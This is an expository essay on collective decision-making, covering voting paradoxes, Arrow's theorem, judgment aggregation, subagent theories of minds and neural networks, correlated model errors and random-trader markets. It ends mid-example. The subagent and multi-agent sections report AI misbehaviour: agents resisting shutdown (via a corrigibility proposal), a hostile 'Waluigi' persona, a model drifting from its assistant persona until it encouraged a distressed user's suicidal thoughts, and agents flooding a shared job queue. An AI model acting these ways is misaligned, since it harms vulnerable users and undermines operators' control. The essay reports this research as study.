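A dealer could exploit the group by charging a small fee for each swap. If the group owns A, he offers C for it, and members 2 and 3 vote to accept. He then offers B for C, and members 1 and 2 accept. Finally he offers A for B, and members 1 and 3 accept. The group has paid three fees and owns A again, so the dealer can repeat the swaps. He couldn't do this to any member alone, since each would refuse one of the three swaps.

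The person who sets the agenda has similar power. If the members vote on two options and then put the winner against the third, whichever option stays out of the first vote wins. An observer can therefore predict the outcome from the agenda, but not from the members' preferences alone. The members' goals have cancelled out, even though each member has a clear goal.

### What Arrow's theorem excludes

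Perhaps majority voting is just a bad rule. Kenneth Arrow, while still a graduate student, asked what any rule could achieve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives his conditions in their modern form:

- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- **Social ordering:** the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
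- **Weak Pareto:** if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- **Non-dictatorship:** no member's strict preferences always become the group's.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** how the group ranks two options depends only on how the members rank those two.

Arrow proved that if there are more than two options, no rule meets all five conditions.

Majority voting fails the social ordering condition. The Borda count, which gives an option more points the higher a member ranks it, always produces a ranking but fails the independence condition. Suppose three voters rank A first, B second and C third, while two rank B first, C second and A third. If first place earns 2 points, second 1 and third 0, B beats A by 7 to 6. If the last two voters then move C to the bottom, A beats B by 8 to 7, although no voter has changed their ranking of A relative to B.

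Independence is the easiest condition to doubt. In the American presidential election of 2000, it would have required any group ranking of Al Gore and George W. Bush to ignore where voters placed Ralph Nader, even though he was on the ballot and relevant to the contest. Weakening the social ordering condition helps less. If the group's strict preferences must still be consistent but its ties need not be, every remaining rule gives a veto to each member of some set.

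A "dictator" in Arrow's sense may not have any power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Zelig, who sits on a committee of three and always adopts the preferences of whoever sits nearest. He is on the winning side of every vote, so he meets Arrow's definition of a dictator, even though he only follows others. So even if a group always does what one member wants, that member may not control it.

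Arrow's theorem also doesn't apply to Harsanyi's sum, which uses how strongly members prefer one option to another. A sum assigns a number to each option, so it can't produce a cycle. Arrow let his rules use only rankings because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. Anyone who uses the sum therefore has to specify how much of Ann's utility is worth a given amount of Bob's, and Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine this.

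### Options along a line

Arrow requires a rule to work for any preferences, but many groups don't need one that does. Suppose three bears are choosing how hot to make their porridge. Papa bear likes it as hot as possible and Mama bear as cold as possible. Baby bear likes it warm, but would rather have it hot than cold. These preferences are "single-peaked", meaning that the options lie along a line, and each bear has a favourite and likes the other options less the further they are from it in either direction.

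Duncan Black showed in 1948 that with an odd number of voters and single-peaked preferences, majority voting never produces a cycle, and the median voter's favourite option wins. Suppose bears are voting on how hot their porridge should be, and the median bear wants it warm. If someone proposes colder porridge, the median bear and every bear who wants it hotter will vote against the change, and together they are a majority. The same argument defeats any proposal for hotter porridge, so warm porridge wins. Morreau (2025) points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that the rankings in Condorcet's cycle are not single-peaked however one arranges the options.

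This result helps explain why median voting worked well in the pollution simulation, where each citizen had a preferred level of pollution and disliked moving away from it in either direction.

Here the group inherits the goal of its middle member. If three people want to spend 10, 20 and 90 on a party, they spend 20, and they would still spend 20 if the third person wanted to spend 900. The rule ignores how much the others lose. It also requires everyone to place the options along the same line, which is less likely when the options differ in several ways. The encyclopedia cites evidence that deliberation sometimes brings preferences closer to this pattern.

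The guarantee fails when the number of voters is even. Suppose one voter ranks C, A, B and another ranks B, C, A. Their preferences are single-peaked on the line B, C, A. A ties with B and B ties with C, yet both voters prefer C to A, so the results don't form a ranking. Adding an invented "phantom" voter with a fixed single-peaked ranking solves this, but that ranking then counts as much as a real voter's.

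### Accepting the premises and rejecting the conclusion

Groups also have to agree on reasons. A three-judge court must find a defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

In the discursive dilemma, every judge is consistent, but the majority finds that there was a contract, that the defendant breached it, and that the defendant isn't liable. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) gives a more extreme case. Three workers are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree that they should do so only if the danger is serious, the device works and they can bear the loss. Each worker rejects a different one of these premises, so a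 majority accepts each premise, but all three workers reject the conclusion.

List and Pettit prove that rules other than majority voting have the same fault. Any rule that accepts every consistent set of individual judgments, treats all members alike and treats all propositions alike (a condition they call systematicity) will sometimes fail to give the group a complete and consistent set of judgments that includes whatever follows from them.

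The proof for three members uses the same pattern as the court example. Let P be "there was a valid contract" and Q "there was a breach". Two judges accept P, two accept Q, and two accept "not both P and Q". The rule treats all members alike and all propositions alike, so its verdict on a proposition depends only on how many members accept it. Since each proposition has two supporters, the rule must accept all three or none. If it accepts all three, the group contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness forces the group to accept "both P and Q" while rejecting P, which is also a contradiction.

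A group can stay consistent by voting only on the premises and accepting whatever follows. The court then finds the defendant liable even though two of its three judges disagree, and the workers give up a pay rise they all wanted to keep. The group can instead vote on the conclusion and revise a premise to fit, but then it rejects a premise that most members accept. Members may also disagree about which propositions are the premises.

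Groups that never hold such a formal vote can run into the same problem over time. A political party might vote in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. If it votes in September on other spending, its earlier decisions may commit it to cuts that most members reject.

### Whether the group has a mind of its own

List and Pettit infer that a consistent group must sometimes hold a view that most of its members reject. In *Group agency and supervenience*, they argue that the group's judgments still depend on its members' whole sets of judgments, so knowing what each member thinks about one proposition doesn't generally reveal what the group thinks about it. Two groups with identical members can also reach different verdicts if they use different procedures. List and Pettit later concluded that such groups are agents in their own right, with "minds of their own".

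Several philosophers accept the theorem but reject that conclusion. Flanagan (2017), in *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?*, argues that the conclusion relies on an unstated premise about how members' attitudes determine a group's intention. Alexander and Morley (2021), in *Accounting for groups*, deny that a group becomes irreducible to its members as soon as it stops treating all propositions alike. They studied how a powerful international regulatory board reached its judgments. For each of List and Pettit's conditions, they found violations that they could explain by looking at the individual members. They think the burden of proof now lies with those who say that real groups are irreducible agents.

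In *Eliminating Group Agency*, Moen (2021) objects that members won't vote honestly. Suppose a committee must give a candidate tenure if she is both a good researcher and a good teacher. One member thinks she is both, a second thinks she is only a good researcher, and a third thinks she is only a good teacher. If the committee votes separately on the two premises, research and teaching, the second and third members can each vote "no" on both, and the candidate is refused tenure, as they wanted. If they care more about the reasons than the outcome, they can get the premises they believe accepted under any of the procedures Moen considers. In both cases, their preferences decide the result regardless of the official procedure.

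This is a good objection to the idea that the procedure gives the group control over its own views, but it doesn't remove the mismatch between the group's views and its members' views. In the first case, the committee's official position is that the candidate is neither a good researcher nor a good teacher, although two of the three members privately believe she is a good researcher and two believe she is a good teacher. The group still holds views that most of its members reject, but now those views are about the premises. The objection doesn't arise when members are honest, and List and Pettit's basic inference stands whether or not we say that the group has a mind.

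### Agreement and deadlock

Judgments have a counterpart to single-peaked preferences. Suppose an odd number of members can stand in a single line so that, on every proposition, all those who accept it are on one side of all those who reject it. The majority's judgments are then the same as those of the person in the middle, so the group is consistent because that person is. But List and Pettit later doubted that even an expert panel would line up this way. Appointing one member to decide everything also guarantees consistency, but it loses whatever the others know.

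A group can instead require more than a simple majority. List and Pettit report that a group voting on *k* propositions will never contradict itself if it accepts only those supported by more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of its members. The court voted on three propositions, so it would need more than two-thirds. This works because fewer than 1/*k* of the members reject any accepted proposition. Even if different members reject each one, together they make up less than the whole group. At least one member therefore accepts everything the group accepts, and since that member's views are consistent, the group's are too.

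Unanimity gives a stronger guarantee, since every member then holds every view the group adopts. But under either rule, the group often has no view. In the court, no more than two of the three judges support any proposition, so the group can't find that there was a contract, that there was a breach, or that the defendant is or isn't liable. Some groups can accept that, but a court has to decide the case.

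## Subagents inside a single mind or model

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, proposed in the prologue to *The Society of Mind* that a single mind is a society of many small processes, which he called agents. In his view, each agent does something simple that needs no thought, and together they produce intelligence.

Minsky (1988), in *Papert's Principle*, gives the example of judging which of two quantities is larger. One agent, Tall, responds to height and another, Thin, responds to thinness. An administrator above them signals "more" when only Tall is active and "less" when only Thin is. When both are active, their signals cancel, the administrator signals nothing, and other agents have to settle the matter. Minsky thought minds generally handle inner conflict this way. According to the *Glossary of Terms* drawn from his book, the longer an agent's subordinates disagree,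 the weaker that agent becomes against its competitors, until others take control. This differs from a deadlocked court, which keeps its authority.

Tall and Thin have functions, but an observer can predict what they do without assuming that they pursue anything. Other theories give the parts of a mind goals of their own. These parts share one body, or one set of weights (the numbers that training adjusts in a neural network), so they can't leave and have to act through the same output. An observer can't question them separately and has to infer them from the behaviour of the whole or by looking inside it.

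### A committee with vetoes

Suppose an agent prefers a pizza with any topping to plain cheese, and prefers pepperoni and mushrooms together to either alone. If it has only one of the two toppings, it won't trade it for the other. Preferences with gaps like this are called "incomplete". They differ from indifference because an indifferent agent would swap one topping for the other if paid a penny, while this agent may still refuse.

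*Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) describes a committee of two in which one member cares only about pepperoni, the other cares only about mushrooms, and each vetoes any swap that makes the pizza worse by their own standard. If they have a cheese pizza and a dealer offers to swap it for a mushroom one, they accept, because one member gains and the other loses nothing. If the dealer then offers pepperoni for the mushroom, the mushroom lover vetoes the swap, but they would accept a pizza with both toppings.

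Nobody can exploit this committee the way the dealer exploited Condorcet's three voters, even though it has no complete ranking of pizzas. Every swap it accepts makes at least one member better off and none worse off, so returning to an earlier pizza would require some member to accept a loss.

Wentworth argued that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences that contain no cycle, although it may need many members. He suggested that people behave roughly like such a committee, because what they want often depends on how they reached their present position. A traveller might prefer New York to Boston when coming from Washington, but Boston to New York when coming from Philadelphia.

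This argument shows only that a committee could have produced the preferences. An agent might also refuse to swap pizzas because it doesn't know which is better.

### Deals between the members

Wentworth later changed his mind, after Nate Soares persuaded him that the committee was missing an opportunity. He and David Lorell explained why in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). In their example, John and David have to share a pizza and have these utilities:

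| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. They could therefore agree in advance to give up these vetoes.

Suppose half the time they start with mushroom and someone offers anchovy, and half the time they start with anchovy and someone offers pepperoni. With their vetoes they refuse every offer, and the expected utility is 1.5 for John and 2 for David. With the deal they accept every offer, and the expected utility rises to 2 for John and 2.5 for David.

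The deal can also leave one of them worse off. If they start with mushroom only 20% of the time, David has to give way much more often than John, and his expected utility falls from 2.6 to 2.2. A lottery in which David gives up his veto with a probability of one in four solves this, because the two swaps then happen equally often and the pair have anchovy as often as before. The only change is that pepperoni replaces mushroom 20% of the time, which raises each one's expected utility by 0.2.

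Wentworth and Lorell argue that a deal like this is available whenever the group prefers B to A but has no preference between either of them and some third option C. The members therefore have a reason to keep making deals until no such gap remains, at which point the group acts as a single utility maximiser. (The committee that chose between pepperoni and mushrooms has no gap of this kind, so its members have nothing to trade.)

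After the full deal, the pair rank sausage first, then pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese. Neither John nor David has that ranking, so the whole has distorted its parts' goals, but both men benefit. Adding their utilities with equal weights, as in Harsanyi's weighted sum, gives the same ranking.

The argument is informal, and Wentworth and Lorell list several weaknesses. John and David look ahead when they make the deal but not when they trade, and they need to agree on which offers are likely. Something has to enforce the deal, because David would rather keep an anchovy pizza once he has one. Parts of a mind have no courts to enforce a deal, but Wentworth and Lorell suggest that evolution or a training process could fill in the missing preferences instead.

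This matters for making AI systems corrigible. Elliott Thornley proposed using incomplete preferences to build agents that don't resist being shut down, and Wentworth and Lorell concluded that his proposal would have to overcome their argument. However, the argument is strongest when the agent actually contains subagents that would gain from a deal. If an agent has gaps in its preferences for some other reason, it isn't clear that anything would lead it to close them.

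### Pooling probabilities

Lee, Kondor and Ngo developed a different theory of subagents, meant for neural networks, in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*. They represent an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, such as the possible next words in a text. If agent *i* gives outcome *o* the probability *P*ᵢ(*o*), its utility for that outcome is log *P*ᵢ(*o*), so it prefers outcomes to which it gives higher probability.

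There are two standard ways to combine such agents. The linear pool averages their probabilities:

*P*(*o*) = *β*₁*P*₁(*o*) + … + *β*ₙ*P*ₙ(*o*),

where the weights *β* add up to 1. This is the same as drawing one member by lot and letting it choose. The logarithmic pool multiplies the probabilities instead:

*P*(*o*) = *P*₁(*o*)^*β*₁ × … × *P*ₙ(*o*)^*β*ₙ / *Z*,

where *Z* rescales the results so that they add up to 1. This amounts to taking the weighted sum of the members' utilities and converting it back into probabilities. It also gives every member a veto, since an outcome to which any member gives zero probability gets zero from the pool. Language models typically end by adding up scores for each word and converting the totals into probabilities, so components that each contribute to the scores are pooling logarithmically.

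A member benefits from joining a pool if its average utility is higher when the pool picks the outcome than when it picks alone. Lee and colleagues prove that when there are only two outcomes, a logarithmic pool of two different members can't benefit one without harming the other. If member *i* gives the first outcome probability *x*ᵢ and the pool gives it *x*, the member's gain is

(*x* − *x*ᵢ) × log(*x*ᵢ / (1 − *x*ᵢ)).

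The logarithm is positive if the member favours the first outcome and negative if it favours the second. The member therefore gains only if the pool gives its favoured outcome a higher probability than the member does. But the pool's probability for each outcome always lies between those of the two members.

Suppose two members have equal weights and give the first of two outcomes probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4. Their odds are 4 and 2/3. The pool's odds are the square root of the product, about 1.63, which gives a probability of about 0.62. The first member loses about 0.25 and the second about 0.09. If both had favoured the first outcome, the less confident member would have gained and the more confident one would have lost.

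Linear pooling fails with any number of outcomes. A member's gain equals its own uncertainty, measured by entropy, minus the pool's uncertainty and a penalty for how far the pool departs from the member. Averaging different distributions produces one with more uncertainty than the members' average, so the average gain is negative and at least one member must lose.

With three or more outcomes, a logarithmic pool can benefit everyone. In the paper's construction, the members agree on a favourite outcome and each has a different second choice:

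| | Favourite | Member 1's second choice | Member 2's second choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.899 | 0.100 | 0.001 |
| Member 2 | 0.899 | 0.001 | 0.100 |
| Pool | 0.978 | 0.011 | 0.011 |

Each member nearly vetoes the other's second choice, and the probability moves to the outcome they both favour. Average utility rises from −0.333 to −0.204 for both. But Lee and colleagues prove that some sets of members can't all benefit, whatever their weights. A member can also benefit while one of its own subagents loses. For example, a person might do well in a hard-working team even though the part of her that wants to sleep does badly.

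### Whether log-probability is a goal

These theorems depend on treating log-probability as an agent's utility. This can look odd, as in the three-outcome example, where each member would get the most utility if its favourite outcome were certain, yet chooses that outcome only 90% of the time when it acts alone. Much of the benefit of joining the group, as defined in the theorem, therefore comes from reducing the member's own randomness.

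A component can also predict an outcome without pursuing it, as the critic in an actor-critic learner does with reward. Lee and colleagues draw on active inference, a theory in which agents predict the outcomes they try to bring about, and point out that language models learn by maximising log-probability. But this training maximises the probability that the whole network assigns to its training text, which doesn't imply that each component favours the outcomes to which it assigns high probability.

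The theory also cannot identify a model's subagents from its outputs. Lee and colleagues prove that if a distribution *P* gives every outcome some probability, it splits into subagents in infinitely many ways. For example, if two subagents have equal weights, one can be almost any distribution *Q* as long as the other is proportional to *P*(*o*)²/*Q*(*o*), because their logarithmic pool is then exactly *P*. A claim that a particular set of subagents exists therefore needs evidence from inside the network.

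### A theorem about good and bad personas

Some users of language models have reported that training a model to be helpful makes it easier to bring out a hostile character. They call this the Waluigi effect, after Luigi's villainous counterpart in Nintendo's games. Lee and colleagues prove a version of it for their model, in which a network is a logarithmic pool of personas. They increase the weight of a benevolent persona, "Luigi", while limiting how much the network's overall behaviour can change. If the limit is tight enough, either an opposing persona must gain weight or other personas on Luigi's side must lose some to offset the increase.

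For example, suppose replies are either kind or hostile. Luigi gives a kind reply a probability of 0.9, Waluigi gives it 0.1 and a neutral persona gives it 0.5. If their weights are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, the pool is kind about 66% of the time. If Luigi's weight then rises to 0.6, keeping the pool at 66% requires raising Waluigi's weight to 0.3 and lowering the neutral persona's to 0.1.

The neutral persona is essential here because the weights must add up to 1, so any weight Luigi gains must come from another persona. The paper highlights a special case in which Waluigi is the only opponent and no other persona loses weight. Luigi's extra weight could then come only from Waluigi, whose weight would have to fall, so this case can't arise when the limit is tight.

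The limit on change matters even more, because developers usually train a model to be kind in order to change its behaviour, and if kind replies can become more common, Waluigi's weight can fall. According to a companion theorem, developers can reduce bad outcomes more, for a given small amount of change, by first bringing out the antagonistic persona and then suppressing it than by reinforcing the good one alone. Lee and colleagues present these results as a theoretical baseline. The personas are components of a probability model and need not match any circuit in a real network.

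### Looking inside networks

Evidence for separate goals depends on where researchers look. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* describes an experiment with up to 1,000 small networks, each trained on one of two tasks. A separate classifier failed to identify a network's task from its weights. The paper's explanation is that very different weights can serve the same goal.

Researchers have had more success studying a network's activity as it runs. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) gave a coding model a list of subtasks and examined its attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier text to the current word. The outputs of 122 heads indicated which subtask the model was about to start. When they copied these outputs into the model as it worked on a program in another language, it carried out the same subtask there in up to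 96% of cases.

But the same heads handled all the subtasks, so one network can pursue many goals without a separate subagent for each. The heads seem to keep rereading the goal from the prompt. When the researchers changed what a larger set of 250 heads read there, the model switched to a different subtask about 94% of the time.

A single model can mix up the goals of the different people it serves. Gupta, Krier and Matlin (2026), in *When Goals Leak Across Relationships*, had a small language model serve two clients with opposite aims, such as keeping cash available and investing for long-term growth. They counted only decisions that the model got right when it served only that client. With both clients in the same conversation, it departed from the current client's goal in 22% of these decisions, and in 11% it chose what the other client wanted.

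As it reads, a language model stores intermediate results for each word and uses them later. Gupta and colleagues erased some of the results stored for the other client's goal, which shifted the model towards the current client. In a larger test, the model had departed from the current client's goal in 166 of 640 decisions. One such erasure corrected 23 of these and caused no new departures. Erasing the current client's goal had the opposite effect. This is good evidence that two goals can compete inside one network, but both goals came from the prompt and were not lasting parts of the model.

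Some competition inside a network is between mechanisms that can be explained without goals. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) describes a circuit that reasons competing with one that copies. Strengthening the reasoning circuit and weakening the copying circuit corrected the model's wrong answers in the examples tested.

Training can also build competing aims into a model's weights. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) studied reward models, which score an AI's answers during training. They trained some to score helpful answers higher, some to score harmless answers higher, and some on both aims. One test used harmless requests that sound dangerous, where an answer should score higher than a refusal. The models trained only for helpfulness were right 91% of the time, those trained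 only for harmlessness 6%, and those trained for both 64%.

About half of the neurons most associated with either helpfulness or safety were associated with both, compared with 30% expected by chance. Switching off these shared neurons in the mixed models lowered accuracy by 10 points on safety tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks. Switching off the neurons specific to one aim changed accuracy by about one point at most. Tanwar and Atanasova also copied activity into the shared neurons from the helpful and the harmless models. On safety tasks, activity from the two sources tended to push the mixed models in opposite directions, but there was little sign of this on helpfulness tasks. The two aims seem to compete largely through the same neurons, so nobody could cleanly remove one and keep the other. These were small models, and larger ones might separate the aims better.

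A model's personas also share internal mechanisms. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) asked three language models to play 275 characters and recorded their average internal activity in each role. The roles differed most in how closely they resembled the models' default character, a helpful assistant. Pushing a model's activity away from the assistant end of this axis made it readier to take on other identities. Some conversations shifted activity the same way without any intervention. One model drifted away from the assistant while talking with a simulated user in distress, and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Keeping its activity within a normal range along the axis reduced the harm.

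Lu and colleagues conclude that training ties models only loosely to the assistant persona. But they recorded the characters one at a time, so their results don't show several personas competing at once. The characters furthest from the assistant were also bards, hermits, tricksters and ghosts rather than antagonistic versions of it. To test the persona theorem, researchers would need to measure an antagonistic persona before and after training strengthens the assistant, and check whether the antagonistic persona grows when the model's overall behaviour changes little.

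## Averaging and markets, where individual aims cancel

Unlike the subagents of one mind, which share a single output, the members of a large group can act separately, and often only the total matters. Suppose a hundred AI agents each manage an equal part of a pension fund. Their instructions set how much to hold in shares, but each agent also leans towards more or less risk, so its holding departs from the instructed level. The fund's holding is the average of theirs, so their leanings can almost cancel out even though the agents never vote or bargain.

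### What averaging removes

Let *σ*² be the variance of one agent's departure from its instructions, a standard measure of how widely it varies. Let *ρ* be the correlation between any two agents' departures, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The variance of the sum of *n* departures contains *n* terms of *σ*², one for each agent, and *n*(*n* − 1) terms of *ρσ*², two for each pair. Averaging divides the sum by *n* and its variance by *n*², which leaves

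variance of the average = *σ*²[*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*].

If the departures are unrelated, averaging over a hundred agents leaves 1% of the variance. If each agent typically strays by 10 percentage points, the fund typically strays by 1. But if *ρ* is 0.5, the bracket equals 0.505, so about half the variance remains and the fund typically strays by 7.1 points. Hiring another thousand agents would barely reduce that, because *n* affects only the second term.

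We can split each departure into a part that all the agents share and a private part. Averaging shrinks the private parts because they cancel, but it leaves the shared part unchanged, so the whole inherits it. This includes any constant bias the agents share, which doesn't show up in the variance. For example, if every agent always holds 5 points too much in shares, so does the fund.

### How alike language models are

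Researchers have mostly measured whether models share errors rather than goals, but the results are relevant because a panel of models passes on a shared leaning just as it does a shared mistake. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied over 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they were from different companies.

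The variance formula also gives the number of independent agents that would average equally well, *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*). For a hundred agents with a correlation of 0.5, it is about two. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven families, which judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and no number of judges with that correlation could be equivalent to more than about 2.6.

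The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. The fact that some questions are harder for everyone explained only 7% of the shortfall, or 13.5% with a finer measure of difficulty. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. Kohli estimated that ten people would supply four to six independent votes on such tasks, although this treats people as interchangeable.

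A majority vote can do worse than the best individual voter. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly.

Some reported correlations are less informative than others. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models. Each error was the forecast probability minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Two forecasters who wrote down unrelated numbers near 50% would also have highly correlated errors, because both would be too low whenever an event happened and too high whenever it didn't.

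Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often all the models fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found average correlations of 0.46 and 0.38 among 15 models on two sets of questions. He then gave 330 maths problems to 67 models. All 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems, so no vote could have found the right answer to those. A statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted that this would happen on only 2.3%.

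Choosing models from different companies adds little protection against shared failures. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026), one agent handed work to another. When both were copies of the same model, both failed on 90% of the tasks where either failed. Using a different model for the second agent weakened this association, but choosing one from a different company didn't weaken it further.

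One reason is that accuracy matters as well as correlation. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, they both accept the same false claim with probability

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Suppose two models are each wrong 10% of the time. If their errors were independent, 1% of false claims would get past both. With a correlation of 0.36, 4.2% would, and lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 3.3%. But if one model in the less correlated pair is wrong 15% of the time, the figure rises to 4.3%, which is no better than the more correlated pair.

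*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) used simple classifiers to read judgments of true and false claims from the internal activity of 15 models. The average correlation was 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. Both models in a pair accepted 9.8% of false claims within families and 8.9% across them. With another type of classifier, this share was slightly higher across families than within them.

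### Copies that make the same choice

Copies of one model can be far more alike than different models are. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 agents that started at the same time to build a game. Each could name its own branch, a separate line of work on the shared code, and 18 chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a swarm to build something impressive, more than half the agents chose either a program that renders images by tracing light or a compiler that can compile itself.

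Agents can also become alike by imitating one another, or they can agree to keep prices high, but copies of an agent can make the same choice without imitation or agreement.

Uniform behaviour is harmless when it only duplicates a title, but dangerous when many agents draw on one resource. Suppose the number of requests from each of a hundred agents varies by about 10 an hour. If the agents vary independently, their total varies by about 100, but with a correlation of 0.5 it varies by about 710. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents shared a job queue with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. Each wanted to get its own jobs through, and together they flooded the queue with programs that checked it 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted only 117 jobs.

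These examples don't show how often such things happen. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all run on its models. It still expects agents in the same situation to behave much more alike than people would.

### Shoppers who choose at random

Group behaviour can still be orderly when individual aims cancel. In 1962 the economist Gary Becker considered households that choose at random from everything they can afford. *A Quick Look at Becker's Irrational Consumer* (Peck, 2006) summarises his result that, on average, these households still buy less of a good when its price rises.

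Suppose a household has $100 for bread and wine, which both cost $1 a unit, and picks at random among all the ways of spending exactly $100. On average it buys 50 units of each. If wine goes up to $2, the household can afford at most 50 units of wine, and its average purchase falls to 25. If it then gets another $50, just enough to buy its old average basket, it buys 37.5 units of wine on average. This is still below 50 because the higher price has removed many of the wine-heavy baskets from its choices.

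With a budget *m* and a wine price *p*, the household buys *m*/(2*p*) units of wine on average. A rational shopper whose utility was the amount of bread times the amount of wine would buy the same amount. An observer who saw only the total for a large town could therefore predict it accurately by assuming a single shopper with this goal, even though no household had any goal.

Becker concluded, in a passage quoted by Fresh Economic Thinking, that the main evidence for treating households "as if" they were rational equally supports treating them as if they were irrational. Data on individual households can distinguish the two, because a household that chooses at random makes choices that contradict one another. *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* surveys six experiments that used Becker's model as an alternative to rational choice.

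The town's demand is smooth only if its households choose independently. The share of its budget that a random household spends on wine typically varies by 29 percentage points, but the average over 10,000 independent households varies by only 0.3 points. If the households' choices had a correlation of 0.5, the average would vary by 20 points.

Israel Kirzner objected at the time that Becker had not eliminated rationality. Langlois (2009) explains in *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction* that Becker assumed households take prices as given. Becker's argument covers how purchases respond to a price but not how traders arrive at one.

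### Traders who bid at random

Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, tested whether random traders could produce sensible prices and trades. They used a continuous double auction, in which buyers can raise their bids and sellers can lower their offers at any time, and a trade happens when a bid meets an offer. Each buyer had a private value for each unit, each seller had a private cost, and the gain from a trade was the difference between the two. A market's efficiency is its traders' total gain divided by the largest total gain possible.

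*Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (Ladley, 2012) describes an experiment in which Gode and Sunder compared three groups of 12 traders. One group was made up of graduate business students. The other two were made up of programs that drew prices at random between 1 and 200 and did not learn. In one of these two groups, the programs could not bid above their value or offer below their cost. The students and the constrained programs both achieved efficiencies close to 99%. The unconstrained programs achieved about 90% or less, and their prices did not settle. Gode and Sunder concluded that a double auction is efficient mostly because of its structure, whatever its traders' motives or intelligence.

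Refusing losses is not enough by itself to maximize traders' total gain. In *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?*, Tubaro (2009) gives an example in which buyers value five units at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, while sellers' costs are 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1. The total gain is largest, at 24 − 9 = 15, when the three highest-value buyers trade with the three lowest-cost sellers. If the buyer at 10 trades with the seller at 9, the buyer at 8 with the seller at 7, and so on, nobody makes a loss, but the total gain is only 5. The auction makes such pairings less likely because the highest bid and the lowest offer take priority, and buyers with high values tend to make higher random bids.

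Efficiency also depends on other details of the auction. Gode and Sunder cancelled all outstanding bids and offers after each trade, so the programs could keep drawing new prices. In *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* (2011), LiCalzi, Milone and Pellizzari simulated 200 constrained traders and found an average efficiency of 91% with this rule and 50% without it.

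In *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, Gjerstad and Shachat dispute Gode and Sunder's description of the ban on losses as a budget constraint enforced by the market. They argue that a buyer can bring more money than a good is worth to her, and that the market's organisers don't know what it is worth to her. The ban is therefore the trader's own refusal to make any deal that would leave her worse off. The objection is convincing. By the standard of prediction, the constrained programs have a very modest goal, and removing it lowered efficiency.

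Gjerstad and Shachat also deny that prices converged. The range of prices narrows within a trading day because the buyers with high values and the sellers with low costs tend to trade early and leave, but it widens again the next day. The median standard deviation of prices was 8.53 with random traders and 1.70 with people. Cliff and Bruten show in *Zero is Not Enough* that random traders' average price can also miss the predicted one when supply and demand are asymmetric. Sunder later wrote in *The importance of structural rationality* (2023) that only some market outcomes depend on traders' intelligence. High efficiency in such an auction is therefore weak evidence that its traders are maximising their profits, while stable prices are better evidence that they are learning.

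### Rational consumers with an irrational total

The converse also fails, because perfectly consistent people can produce an inconsistent total. Suppose a farmer owns 60 sacks of wheat and a weaver owns 60 bolts of cloth. The farmer always wants two sacks for every bolt, and the weaver wants two bolts for every sack. Cloth costs $1 a bolt. Each sells what he or she owns at the going price and spends the proceeds:

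| | Wheat at $1 a sack | Wheat at $2 a sack |
|---|---|---|
| Farmer | 40 sacks, 20 bolts | 48 sacks, 24 bolts |
| Weaver | 20 sacks, 40 bolts | 15 sacks, 30 bolts |
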